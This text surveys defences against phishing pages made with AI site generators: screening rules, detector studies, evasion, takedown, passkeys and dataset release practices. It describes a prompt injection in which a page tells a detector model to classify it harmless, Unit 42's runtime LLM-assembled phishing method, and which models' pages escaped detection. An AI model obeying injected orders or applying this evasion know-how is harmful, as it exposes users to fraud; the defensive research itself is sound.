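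Suppose also that Rule A flags every site that Rule B does. Rule A alone then flags 194,955 sites, which have a login form but no suspicious brand. Of these, 150 (0.08%) are deceptive. That is about four times the 0.02% rate among all the sites that Rule B passes, so a login form is still a sign of possible fraud, but it is far too weak to justify reviewing every site that has one.

Reviewers don't have to see every site that Rule B flags, because the service can first ask for proof of permission. If 3,000 of the 4,995 honest customers provide it and none of the criminals can, 2,795 sites remain for review. Of these, 800 are deceptive, which raises precision to 28.6%. If the service instead automatically banned every customer Rule B flags, without asking for proof, it would shut out about six honest customers for each criminal.

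Rule B's precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of sites that are deceptive. With 100 deceptive sites in the million, the rule would catch 80 and still flag about 5,000 honest ones, a precision of 1.6%. Reviewers would check nearly as many sites as before but find a tenth as many deceptive ones. A service needs to know its base rate before it decides how many reviewers to hire.

### Products that can ban secret fields

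Some products, such as survey tools, avoid this problem because their honest users have no need to ask for passwords. Microsoft runs automated reviews that look for malicious password collection in Forms, and its support page tells people who want to avoid a phishing flag not to ask for sensitive information such as passwords. A rule like Rule A works well here because a password field is nearly always a mistake or an attack.

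OpenAI similarly bars developers who submit apps to it from collecting payment card data, passwords or one-time codes, among other things.

Standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, separate requests for credentials from requests for ordinary details. Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, lets a tool request ordinary details through a form but forbids it to ask for passwords, access keys or payment credentials there. For those, the tool must send the user to a separate web address. Agent Client Protocol, which adopted this separation from the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol, also requires the user's software to show which site it is about to open and get consent first. This gives the user a chance to notice a wrong address before typing anything, though it doesn't prove that the site is legitimate.

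A site generator can't ban login forms, because its customers need them. But it could offer a ready-made sign-in component that it maintains, and make that the easiest option. Custom code that handles passwords would then become rarer among honest sites, which would make it a better sign of phishing. The improvement would depend on how many customers used the component.

### A test on structured interfaces

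Some agents build interfaces without writing web code. With A2UI, an open standard still in early public preview, an agent sends a structured description of the buttons, text fields and other components, and the user's software draws them from an approved catalogue. This prevents the agent from running its own code, but it can still request a password by labelling an ordinary text field.

In *AegisUI* (March 2026), Uddin and Hajira tested whether simple detectors could find malicious descriptions of this kind before the software draws them. They generated 3,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious descriptions for five kinds of product: booking, online shopping, data dashboards, form submission and workflow approval. They made each malicious description by altering a harmless one.

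| Attack family | Number | What the attack changes | How the best detector did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow anomaly | 258 | Approvals happen before the required checks | Middling |
| Phishing interface | 232 | An ordinary form gains password or card fields | Reliable |
| Data leakage | 228 | A display shows private internal data | Good, but missed data whose names contained no obvious keyword |
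| Manipulative interface | 207 | A harmless label hides a destructive action | Worst |
| Layout abuse | 75 | Many extra layers and filler parts | Caught every one |

A program reduced each description to 18 numbers, such as the count of components, the depth of nesting and how often words like "password" appeared. Uddin and Hajira then compared three detectors on these numbers. Isolation Forest divides the data at random and treats examples that separate quickly as unusual. The autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to compress and rebuild harmless examples, so a description it rebuilds badly is probably unusual. Random Forest combines 400 decision trees trained on examples labelled as harmless or malicious.

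The test used 600 harmless and 200 malicious descriptions. The last column below applies the same recall and false-alarm rates to a service where only 0.1% of descriptions are malicious.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 75.7% | 43.5% | 55.2% | 87 | 28 | 0.9% |
| Autoencoder | 79.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 147 | 39 | 1.1% |
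| Random Forest | 98.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% | 148 | 3 | 12.9% |

Random Forest did best, but it needs examples of attacks to learn from. Uddin and Hajira consider the autoencoder more practical for a new service because it needs only harmless examples and caught just one attack fewer. They set its threshold to flag about 5% of the harmless training examples, and it flagged 6.5% of the harmless test examples. They think this false-alarm rate is acceptable while a service is only logging alerts, but too high for automatic blocking.

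The synthetic data limit these results. Uddin and Hajira designed both the attacks and the measurements meant to detect them. Their phishing attack inserts fields with names like "password" and "credit card", and one of the 18 measurements counts those words. Real attackers can choose other names, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test anyone trying to avoid detection.

The harmless examples are probably too easy as well. None of the five products is a sign-in screen, so the test can't measure how often a detector would flag a legitimate one, which is the main difficulty for a site generator. The 18 numbers also don't cover brands or web addresses, so the study doesn't test the brand-beside-credentials rule, and these detectors would have little basis for distinguishing a fake bank login from a real one.

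Even on data of this kind, the false-alarm rate is uncertain. Three false alarms in 600 could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 1.5%, or from about 1,000 to nearly 15,000 false alarms per million descriptions. The scores also come from a single split into training and test data, so it isn't clear how much they would change with a different split.

The pattern of failures is more likely than the scores to carry over to real products. Most of the 52 attacks that Random Forest missed changed one or two parts of a large interface. The detector used totals and averages for the whole description, so one deceptive button among 20 components barely changed them. Uddin and Hajira suggest judging each component separately. A filter for websites should do the same, because a password field under a bank's name is as dangerous on a long page as on a short one.

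### What code filters miss

A fake investment dashboard may not ask for any secret, because victims send the money themselves. Rule B can't flag such a page. The code might contain a bank account number or a wallet address, which the service could compare with reports from earlier victims, but the operators may give payment details in a chat instead. Banks and hosts have more evidence because they can see the payments and the complaints.

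Pages that name no brand also pass Rule B. The form on Tencent's EdgeOne pages was plain, and victims knew whose login it was only from the email. To flag such forms, the service would have to return to something like Rule A and accept its false alarms. A history of similar forms on the same account, or a complaint from someone who received the email, would be a better reason to review a page.

The filter can't check changes made after a customer downloads the code. Somebody can add a brand or a destination for the submitted data on a server that the generator doesn't control. A service can keep a record of the code it exports, which would help investigators trace a page used in an attack but wouldn't prevent the attack. For pages that the service hosts itself, the check at publication mostly solves this problem.

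The filter can also miss an interface that is a picture, because the words in a picture don't appear in the code. A picture can't collect a password by itself, but it can deceive someone by showing a false account balance, for example. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how readily image generators produce pictures that serve a harmful purpose without looking shocking. Its 669 requests covered five such purposes, including "interface simulation", which means imitating digital interactions to support deception or abuse.

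The 11 image generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. Separately, five people compared 100 pictures with text versions of the same content and rated the pictures more useful for the harmful purpose. The gap was largest for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces.

Existing safety detectors missed most of the harmful pictures in a test by Zhu and colleagues, which used 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of similar types. Given only the picture, five dedicated detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful ones. One of them, Llama Guard 4, improved from 14.6% to 43% when it also received the request that produced the picture. A site generator has the request, so it should pass that request to the detector.

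A much more effective method checks each picture against the five purposes. For each purpose, a general-purpose model checks whether the picture has relevant content, whether that content is harmful, whether the visual form supports the harm, and whether any context makes the picture harmless. With GPT-5.4, this method caught 90.8% of the harmful pictures, compared with 62.6% when the same model applied a general safety policy. It needed an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one.

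Neither approach flagged any of the 200 harmless pictures, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%. These pictures showed everyday, educational and administrative scenes rather than honest copies of a real company's screens, which are much harder to tell from fakes. The 90.8% covers all five purposes together, so the figure for simulated interfaces alone could be higher or lower.

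The filter already runs the site in an isolated browser, so a simpler remedy in many cases is to take a screenshot and read the words in it with text-recognition software. Ji and colleagues found the brand names on their generated pages this way. With this method, the brand check works whether the name is in the markup or in a picture, but the filter still has to find the secret field.

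## Scanning pages after they are published

Once a page is online, hosts, mail filters and browsers can compare its address with the brand it shows. A thief's copy of the credit union's login page may match the freelancer's version line for line, but the thief normally can't put it on the credit union's domain. A generator doesn't have this evidence while it writes the code.

A host has the customer's account, the stored files and a record of who visits the page. A mail filter has the message as well as the link, and the message would have helped with the unbranded form on Tencent's EdgeOne. But a filter that checks links on delivery can't detect changes the attacker makes to the page an hour later. The browser loads the page on the victim's device after all redirects, so it can check the same page the victim sees. It also has the least time to do so, because the user is waiting. *PhreshPhish*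 (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) puts the acceptable delay at a few hundred milliseconds.

### Matching logos to addresses

Phishpedia, published in 2021, is a widely studied reference-based detector. It works in four steps:

1. It takes a screenshot, and a neural network finds the logo.
2. A second network compares that logo with stored logos of 277 brands.
3. If the closest match is similar enough, the tool treats the page as presenting itself as that brand.
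4. It checks whether the page's domain belongs to the brand, and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

PhishIntention, from 2022, also checks whether a page asks for credentials. It recognises the shapes of forms and login buttons, and can follow a button to the page behind it. This avoids false alarms on pages that only display a logo, such as a news article about PayPal, but misses phishing pages whose form the tool can't find.

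Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the largest independent test of Phishpedia and PhishIntention, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They used 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, which imitated 270 brands. Phishpedia caught 61.0% of them and PhishIntention caught 52.2%.

Phishpedia missed many phishing pages because its reference logos were out of date. When the researchers added just 103 newer images to its list of 3,064, its recall on the 312,355 phishing pages imitating brands it covered rose from 74.5% to 88.0%, an increase of about 42,000 pages detected.

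The same study measured false alarms on 2,500 snapshots of popular legitimate sites. Phishpedia wrongly flagged 16.2% of them, mostly because it mistook an unlisted company's logo for one on its list. PhishIntention flagged none. But the snapshots show only 100 sites, once a month for 25 months, so they are far from independent. If each site is counted once, PhishIntention's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

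### Asking a language model who owns the logo

A list of 277 brands leaves out most credit unions. In *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) replaced the list with a language model, because a model has learned which domains belong to many companies. Their detector, PhishLLM, extracts any words in the logo and generates a short description of its shape and colours. The model, GPT-3.5 in their tests, then uses this text to name the domain that the logo belongs to.

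Models sometimes invent domains, so PhishLLM checks that the domain its model gives for a brand is live and that an image search for its logo finds a match. Without these checks, the precision of its brand recognition fell from 100% to 78%. If the brand's domain differs from the page's, the model checks the page's text to see whether the page asks for credentials. If the page doesn't, the tool clicks the most likely login buttons and examines the pages they open.

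Before raising an alarm, PhishLLM also checks whether the page's domain appears in Google's index. Many companies own several domains, and a bank's second domain would otherwise look like an impostor. PhishLLM treats indexed domains as legitimate because phishing sites rarely last long enough to be indexed. However, a phishing page on an established site that a criminal has broken into would also pass this check.

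Liu and colleagues compared the three detectors on 6,075 phishing and 6,075 legitimate sites, on 90,000 sites gathered over 30 days that had newly issued certificates, and on 2,773 pages from public phishing feeds.

| | Phishpedia | PhishIntention | PhishLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set: precision | 92.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Balanced set: recall | 43.9% | 33.9% | 75.0% |
| Balanced set: seconds per page | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
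| New sites: precision | 45% | 90% | 95% |
| New sites: phishing sites found | 178 | 107 | 1,340 |
| New sites: recall on a sample of 3,000 | 7% | 4% | 70% |
| Public feeds: recall | 66% | 47% | 88% |

PhishLLM's advantage is largest on the new sites, where 1,105 of the 1,340 phishing pages it found imitated brands missing from the older tools' list. Its 70% recall on these sites is a rough estimate, because at that rate the sample would have contained only about 64 phishing pages.

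More than half of the 339 pages that PhishLLM missed in the public feeds were cryptocurrency scams. These scams have visitors connect a wallet, scan a code or download an app instead of entering credentials, so the credential check doesn't detect them. Fake dashboards get past a filter on code for the same reason.

Liu and colleagues also tested phishing pages with an added sentence telling the model to classify them as harmless. When the detector's own instructions told the model to ignore any orders in the page's text, recall on the credential check fell only from 92% to 91%. Without that instruction, recall fell to 3%.

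### Reading the source on the user's device

PhishLLM sends material from each page to outside companies and costs about $6 per thousand pages, so it is poorly suited to checking every page a person visits. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's *PhishLang*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, runs entirely on the user's computer. It discards most of a page's layout code and keeps the parts that address or affect the visitor, such as headings, links, forms, buttons and scripts. MobileBERT, a small language model with 25 million parameters, then classifies the page as phishing or legitimate. On a cheap laptop processor with 2 gigabytes of memory, this typically took 0.73 seconds, not counting the time to load the page.

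Saha Roy and Nilizadeh trained the model on part of a collection of 22,419 phishing and 26,000 legitimate pages. In a comparison on 5,000 pages, half of them phishing, it had a precision of 93% and a recall of 95%. They also ran it on newly certified domains for three and a half months, during which it scanned 42.7 million domains and flagged 25,796. Of 2,500 flagged domains checked by hand, 95.5% were phishing.

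These two results are hard to reconcile. The scores on the balanced set imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 7% of the legitimate pages. At that rate, it would have flagged about three million legitimate domains in the live run. The most likely explanation is that most new domains are much easier to clear than the established sites in the test set, since many are parked or nearly empty. The 95.5% is therefore good evidence about a feed of new domains but little help in estimating false alarms in ordinary browsing, where people mostly visit established sites.

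The manual check found false alarms, including 14 simple login forms that sent no data and imitated nobody. A half-finished page from a site generator can look the same, regardless of who ordered it.

To test the browser extension, the researchers built 500 phishing sites imitating the 50 most targeted brands, with data collection disabled. PhishLang flagged 457 of them (91.4%) on the first visit. Google Safe Browsing, the warning service built into Chrome, flagged 44.2% in its enhanced mode, and McAfee's tool, the best of the commercial products, flagged 45.4%. After a week, Safe Browsing had reached 67.2% and the best commercial tool 82.2%. However, nobody had sent these sites to victims, so services that learn from reports and traffic had little data to use. The test also included no legitimate sites, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a tool can catch more phishing by raising more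 of them.

PhishLang doesn't check whether a page's address matches the brand it shows. An exact copy of a login page has nearly the same source as the original, so the tool can only use small differences to tell them apart, such as where the links and the form lead. Attackers can also change the source without changing how the page looks. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh tested 15 kinds of such changes, and the most effective got 20.9% of phishing pages past the model. After they altered the tool and retrained it on such pages, that figure fell to 1.5%.

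### Different scores for the same tool

PhishIntention's recall was 34% on Liu and colleagues' balanced set, 47% on their public feeds and 52% in the test by Ji, Lee and colleagues, but 96% in Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's comparison. The 96% comes from a collection assembled by Phishpedia's developers, several of whom also worked on PhishIntention, so the brands in it probably match the tool's list unusually well. A recall figure for a reference-based detector therefore means little unless readers know which brands were tested, and comparisons between tools are useful only when the tools are tested on the same pages.

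Flaws in the data can also inflate scores. Phishing pages disappear quickly, so a program that visits too late saves a takedown notice or an error page under the label "phishing". A model trained on such data can score well by learning to recognise text like "404 Not Found". When Dalton and colleagues cleaned two public datasets, they removed 65.5% of the phishing samples from one and 43.8% from the other.

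### Scores at realistic base rates

Dalton and colleagues built the PhreshPhish dataset to test detectors under more realistic conditions. It contains about 617,000 pages, 250,000 of them phishing, collected between July 2024 and December 2025. The test pages are all newer than the training pages. The researchers removed test pages that closely resembled a training page, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing a phishing kit. They also dropped some of the easiest phishing pages and added legitimate pages from the most imitated brands.

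They drew 975 smaller test sets from the result, with base rates between 0.05% and 5%. They trained three models of their own and gave a fourth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each page's address and source with no training examples. They didn't test Phishpedia or the other named detectors. The table gives each model's precision when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the phishing pages.

| Base rate | Linear model | Small neural network | Fine-tuned text model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
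|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 89.6% | 90.5% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 85.8% | 78.6% |
| 1% | 21.9% | 23.4% | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| 0.5% | 12.2% | 13.2% | 37.4% | 26.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 15.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 8.9% | 3.9% |

The best model goes from one false alarm in 40 flags to more than ten false alarms for each phishing page. The precision formula gives a false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 0.8% throughout. That rate might be acceptable for selecting pages for human review, but a browser that blocked about one in 150 legitimate pages would be too disruptive, and its users would soon learn to click through the warnings.

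The same arithmetic applies to PhishLLM. It reached 95% precision on new sites, about 2% of which were phishing, judging by its recall and the number of phishing pages it found. It wrongly flagged roughly 70 of 88,000 legitimate sites, or 0.08%. If one site in a thousand were phishing instead of one in fifty, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 47%.

As with requests, a host can use a quick check to pick out suspicious pages for a slower detector. Phishing is far more common among these pages than among all the pages it hosts. Combining the two tools helps less if they make the same mistakes.

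### Generated pages without logos

Logo matching catches generated pages less often than real phishing kits. Ji and colleagues tested 14 models and ran Phishpedia, a logo-matching detector, on every page that rendered. It flagged 15.5% of the generated pages (4,348 of 28,121) and 53.1% of the real kits (34 of 64). The main reason is that only 18.2% of generated pages carry a recognisable logo, though 84.4% carry the brand's name. Kits are easier to catch because they contain real logo files.

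The study also reports detection rates near 87% for Facebook and Amazon, but only for pages made by GPT 4.1. Across all models, Phishpedia flagged 33% of the Facebook pages produced by ordinary requests, 16% of the Amazon pages, and 11% of the PayPal and Wells Fargo pages.

The overall 15.5% includes thousands of poor pages that would have fooled few people, so it is more useful to compare how many of each model's pages Phishpedia flagged with how many worked.

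| Source of the pages | Flagged by Phishpedia | Functional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 67% | 90% |
| Gemini | 48% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 | 29% | 50% |
| Llama 4 | 20% | 79% |
| GPT 5 | 6% | 34% |
| Daredevil (uncensored) | 3% | 29% |
| Dolphin (uncensored) | 1% | 9% |
| Real kits | 53% | 58% |

Phishpedia caught GPT 4.1's pages more often than it caught the kits. Llama 4 is more worrying because at least 1,209 of its 2,037 pages both worked and went unflagged. A better-looking page isn't always safer for the attacker. Phishpedia flagged 28% of the pages that models made from a screenshot of the real site and 10% of the rest, though the gap is partly because the uncensored models couldn't accept screenshots as input.

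Missing logos don't explain all the pages Phishpedia missed. The automatic check found PayPal's logo on 229 of Llama 4's 517 PayPal pages, but Phishpedia flagged at most 10 of them. A logo drawn in code may be close enough to the original for one tool to recognise but not another. For Wells Fargo, Phishpedia flagged 9 of the 19 kits and 620 generated pages, although the automatic check had found no logos there. This is further evidence that the 18.2% is too low.

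These findings don't show that generated pages escape detection in general. When researchers hosted generated and human-made pages in 2023, security tools flagged both at similar rates. Ji and colleagues tested only one detector, of the kind that generated pages are most likely to defeat. Their rule about brand names beside login or payment forms doesn't need a logo, and it is simple to apply after publication because a host can check whether the page's domain belongs to the named brand. The host would still have to check for permission before removing a page, because the freelancer's draft may be hosted on the generator's domain.

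### A trace in the styling

Ji and colleagues also noticed that generated pages might be recognisable from their styling code. This code has rules for layout, such as spacing, width and rounded corners, and for typography, such as font and line height. The models wrote plenty of layout rules for their login forms, and 63.8% of the generated pages with forms set the spacing inside the form. But the models seldom wrote typography rules for forms, although such rules were prominent on the real sites.

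The proposed explanation is that a large company applies one set of design rules to its whole website, while a model writes each page separately and leaves the text to the browser's defaults. Kits, by contrast, contain outdated styling commands from the old pages they were copied from, which models almost never write.

Ji and colleagues suggest using the imbalance as one of several signals in a detector, but they didn't measure how well it separates phishing pages from legitimate ones. It will probably be less useful than the brand check. The comparison was with the login pages of four very large companies, and a small firm's site may never have had careful typography. A page can also set its font once for the whole document, so a detector would find nothing on the form.

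The trace may also be temporary. GPT 5's buttons already resembled the open models' buttons less than those resembled each other, and a model that writes better web pages will presumably write fuller styling. The models in this study wrote plain page files from scratch. Site generators such as v0 and Lovable usually build on ready-made styling libraries that include typography, so their pages may never have had the trace.

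If the trace does persist, it will also appear on legitimate AI-made sites, a weakness it shares with every other sign of AI authorship.

### Pages that hide from scanners

All these detectors need to reach the same page as the victim. Trend Micro's 2025 report on fake verification pages describes links that lead first to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to check that the visitor is human. An automated scanner stops there and records a harmless page, but a person who solves the puzzle goes on to the fake login.

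Saha Roy and Nilizadeh found 261 phishing sites that PhishLang had missed but other security tools had caught. Of these, 82 were behind CAPTCHAs, and PhishLang recognised all but two of them once the researchers got past the CAPTCHAs by hand. They didn't automate this step because solving CAPTCHAs by program breaks many sites' terms of service. Dalton and colleagues note that most pages with CAPTCHAs are on legitimate sites, so blocking them all isn't an option.

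Trend Micro recommends following the redirects, watching trusted hosting domains more closely for abuse, and training staff to be suspicious of unexpected verification pages. A check in the browser is much less hindered by the verification puzzle because it can run after the person has solved it. The host can also read the page's code to see where it sends people afterwards.

Early in 2026, Unit 42 researchers demonstrated a phishing method that is harder to catch by scanning. They built a page that contained nothing malicious when it first loaded. It then requested code from a public language-model service and assembled a phishing page inside the visitor's browser. A scan of the stored files would find no fake login, and the code could differ on every visit. The code also came from the address of a respected AI company, which network filters tend to trust. Unit 42 was demonstrating the method,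 not reporting a criminal campaign.

Unit 42 mainly proposes analysing what a page does while it runs in the browser. It also suggests that employers restrict AI services they haven't approved, and that the companies behind those services strengthen their safeguards. Those safeguards matter because the attack depends on a model answering a request, so screening requests and accounts is relevant here too. The finished page must also appear on the victim's screen. A detector that takes a screenshot in the browser at that moment can compare the logo and address as usual, which is impossible from the original file alone.

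### Shared domains and reputation

Many security tools judge an address partly by its reputation, which depends on things like the domain's age, popularity and past behaviour. This works against newly registered domains but works badly on a site generator, where every customer's page sits under one old and popular domain. A new phishing page there starts with the good reputation built by thousands of honest customers. According to Dalton and colleagues, the most common domains in phishing links in August 2025 were often legitimate services that host other people's content, such as Vercel and Blogspot.

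A filter that blocks the whole domain cuts off all those customers. One that blocks only the phishing subdomain has to block another each time the attacker opens one, and opening one may be free. To handle this, PhishLLM keeps a list of hosting services and skips the popularity check for them. Comparing brand and domain still works there, and may even be more reliable, because few banks run their customer login on a generator's free subdomain.

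Shared domains also hide new pages from researchers. PhishLLM's field study and PhishLang's live run both took their sites from public logs of the security certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. If a host covers all its subdomains with a single certificate, a customer's new page never appears in the logs. Both studies therefore probably missed much of what criminals publish through site generators.

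Generators could make reputation more useful by publishing unverified customers' pages on a separate domain. Filters could then treat those pages with more caution without affecting established businesses. Generators can also add their domain to the Public Suffix List so that browsers treat each subdomain as a separate site.

### Reporting and takedown

A report about a phishing page can go to the company that hosts it, the registrar that sold the domain, or the services that supply browsers with lists of dangerous addresses. A useful report includes the full address, a screenshot, the time, and instructions for reaching the page if it is hidden from some visitors. If the page is on a shared domain, only the host can remove it without affecting other pages, because the registrar can act only against the generator's whole domain.

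Adding a page to a blocklist is in principle faster than having it removed, because it doesn't need the host's cooperation. But a blocklist protects only people whose browser uses it, while removal protects everyone until the attacker publishes the page elsewhere.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh measured both during their live run in late 2023 and early 2024. When PhishLang found a phishing site, they checked four blocklists and reported the site to its host and to any blocklist that didn't have it. They then checked every ten minutes for up to a week. The table shows the results for 1,595 ordinary phishing sites.

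| Who acted | Before the report | After the report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 50.9% | 84.3% | 3.7 hours |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 34.3% | 74.3% | 5.9 hours |
| OpenPhish | 22.6% | 47.1% | 3.8 hours |
| PhishTank | 14.8% | 36.9% | 7.3 hours |
| Hosts and registrars | 39.2% | 61.0% | 4.5 hours |

Reporting probably helped, but the study had no comparison group of unreported sites, and some of the reported ones would have ended up on the lists anyway. Four hours is a long time for a page whose link went out in a single burst of messages. After a week, nearly four in ten sites were still online.

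Safe Browsing listed a smaller share of sites with CAPTCHAs or QR codes, 66% after the reports. The study also gives low rates of removal by hosts for evasive sites like these, but those figures match PhishTank's exactly in all five evasive categories. This looks like a copying error, so the removal figures are best disregarded.

Hosts vary widely in how quickly they remove pages. The DeepSite pages on Hugging Face took up to 13 days to disappear, while Lovable promises to act within 24 hours of confirming a violation. A generator that hosts its customers' pages could be much quicker than either, because it can take a page offline in seconds while somebody reviews the report, and restore it if the report was wrong.

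### What passkeys protect

Passkeys protect a login even when every scanner fails. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in a password manager. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

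Passkeys protect against phishing because the browser ties each one to the domain where the user created it. On a fake page at another address, the browser has no matching passkey to offer, so even a victim who believes the page is real has nothing to type. This also defeats kits such as Tycoon that relay passwords and one-time codes to the real site within seconds, because the device won't sign a challenge for the real domain while the browser is on a different one.

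Passkeys don't protect an account if an attacker can get in another way. Many services still accept a password when a passkey isn't available, so a fake page can claim that the passkey has failed and ask for the password and a texted code. Passkeys also don't help once malware or remote-control software is running on the victim's computer, as in the campaigns that used Lovable pages to distribute such software.

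Card payments don't work this way. A card number is the same on every website, and customers expect to type it into shops they have never used before, so a fake checkout can ask for it without involving the bank's domain. Some banks ask the customer to approve an online payment in their app. That stops a thief who has only the card details, but a customer who believes the parcel fee or the bargain is real will approve the payment.

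A victim who pays by bank transfer signs in to the real bank, where the passkey works because both the domain and the customer are genuine. The deception happened earlier, on the fake dashboard, so only the bank's checks on the payment can still stop the loss.

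## Releasing datasets with placeholders and usage restrictions

Researchers who publish data for training models to write web pages can guard against misuse before there are any requests to screen or pages to scan. They can leave material out, replace it with made-up content, or set conditions on how the data is used. They have very little control over the files once other people have downloaded them, so most of the protection has to be in the release itself.

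A typical entry in these datasets is a screenshot of a web page with the code that produces it. A model trained on many such pairs learns to write code that matches a screenshot. Some datasets add written instructions, recordings of a person using the page, or checks that its buttons work. *WebCode2M* (2024), a training set, has 2.56 million real pages. Test sets, which measure how well a model does the task, can be much smaller. *Design2Code* (2024) has 484 pages.

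Copying a page from a screenshot is also one of the main things a phisher wants from a model. A dataset that improves a model's copies of shop homepages will probably improve its copies of bank login pages too, even if it contains no bank pages. Several dataset papers therefore mention phishing, although the datasets are meant to help honest developers.

### Warnings and promises

*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026), which introduces a test set called WebIGBench, briefly warns that a capable generator could clone real websites for phishing or impersonation. *Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same brief warning about MobileForge, its test set of 309 screens from 29 real phone apps. The two teams share some members, so the warnings are not independent.

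Other papers mention different kinds of misuse. In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) worry about copies of protected designs. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026), which uses people's feedback to improve generated interfaces, mentions designs that manipulate users' decisions, which is closer to dark patterns than to phishing.

The table shows what six releases offer in response. It includes *Video2Code* (2026), which trains models to rebuild a page from a video of somebody using it.

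| Release | Misuse named | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Design2Code* | Malicious websites; code for licensed websites | A promise of guidelines on acceptable and unacceptable uses |
| *WebCode2M* | Misuse of models trained on the data | An image filter and a profanity filter |
| WebIGBench | Phishing and impersonation | A promise of documentation, including ethical guidelines |
| *Video2Code* | Imitation of existing interfaces | A promise of documentation on intended research use |
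| Wu and colleagues | Phishing, impersonation and counterfeit apps | A research-only licence |
| Dou and colleagues | Copies of protected designs | A statement that the materials are "intended for research" |

None of these statements specifically mentions fake login, payment or dashboard pages, or calls for developers who use the data to filter what their models produce. Guidelines alone provide no check on whether people follow them. The filters in *WebCode2M* remove data before training, and a profanity filter won't catch a convincing copy of a bank's login page.

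The checklist that authors complete for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks how they have safeguarded models and data with a high risk of misuse. It gives usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters as examples. The copy attached to *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (2026) also suggests monitoring for misuse. But authors decide for themselves whether their work is risky. *I-WebGenBench* (2026), which tests models on scientific web applications, reports no significant risk, which is easy to accept. *Phase-wise MLLM Tuning for Multi-framework WebUI Code Generation* (2026) also says it releases nothing high-risk. This is less obvious, because it trains models to write web interfaces, a skill that WebIGBench says could help phishers.

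A usage statement would be more useful if it told developers what to check for before they offer a trained model to the public. The obvious check is for pages that ask for a password or other secret under a brand the customer hasn't shown a right to use. Dataset authors can't run this filter for other people, but they could recommend it and supply pages for testing it.

### What placeholders are for

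A synthetic placeholder is an invented name, text, image or account that stands in for a real one. Some datasets are entirely synthetic, such as WebSight, from 2024, which contains two million pairs of generated code and screenshots. *Design2Code* and *WebCode2M*, which appeared within weeks of it, used real pages.

Invented pages tend to be simple. *WebRenderBench* (Lai, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared its 45,100 pages from real company websites with Web2Code, a dataset written mostly by language models. Web2Code's pages averaged about 20 HTML tags, while even the simplest group of real pages averaged 447. Researchers who want realistic pages without real people's data therefore often start from a real site and replace parts of it.

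Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, did this most thoroughly. They built six working imitation sites, in Russian, for testing AI agents that use the web. The sites include a marketplace, a rail-ticket seller and a hotel search, all modelled on real platforms. Each replacement has its own purpose:

- **Privacy.** The accounts, payment cards and passenger records are invented, so the release contains no personal data.
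- **Copyright.** Openly licensed photographs replace the originals in the shop catalogues, and a spreadsheet records the source and licence of every image.
- **Repeatable tests.** The payment page reaches no outside system, so an agent can "buy" the same ticket a thousand times. The software also moves travel dates forward so that old tasks don't expire.
- **Fair tests.** The team removed logos and recognisable web addresses so that an agent can't rely on its memory of a famous site. A script also gave the book catalogue new authors, titles and series names.

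The stated reasons for using placeholders don't include preventing misuse, and the ethics statement doesn't discuss it. The placeholders may still reduce misuse, but nobody designed or tested them for that.

Lai and colleagues replaced many images with local files of matching proportions, because their saved pages depended on pictures and videos stored on other servers, which might not load during a test. This presumably removed some logos by accident, but a logo stored with the company's own page could have stayed. They also had language models rewrite some of the text, and said they would remove personal information before releasing the data.

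*WebHarbor* (2026), by contrast, rebuilds websites for training and testing agents, and keeps logins, bookings and payments inside a controlled local copy. But some of its visual material comes from the original services, and the release includes a request that anyone who reuses it respect other people's rights. The agents can't disrupt a real account or booking system, but the release may still contain real brand material. Readers therefore can't learn much from the label "synthetic environment" about whether a dataset would help somebody imitate a company.

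### Whether placeholders reduce misuse

If a dataset has placeholders in place of real card numbers, nobody can steal the numbers from it and a model can't learn them from it. If the researchers have removed a bank's name and logo, nobody can take a finished copy of the bank's page straight from the download.

Placeholders do much less to limit what a model learns. A login page for an invented bank still shows where the password field goes, how to label it and what the button looks like. These details hardly differ between banks. A user can then give the model the real bank's name or upload a screenshot of its page.

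Replacing a placeholder takes very little work. Lai and colleagues told the models they tested to write "example.jpg" wherever the page needed a picture. Their software then inserted the relevant images by matching parts of the generated page to the original. An attacker copying one login page may need to replace only the logo.

General-purpose models also learn about many brands before they're trained on a specialised dataset. Emelyanov and colleagues removed brand cues because they thought models might have memorised well-known platforms. Most of the pages that Ji and colleagues generated named the requested brand. Leaving those brands out of one later dataset wouldn't reliably erase what a model has learned about them.

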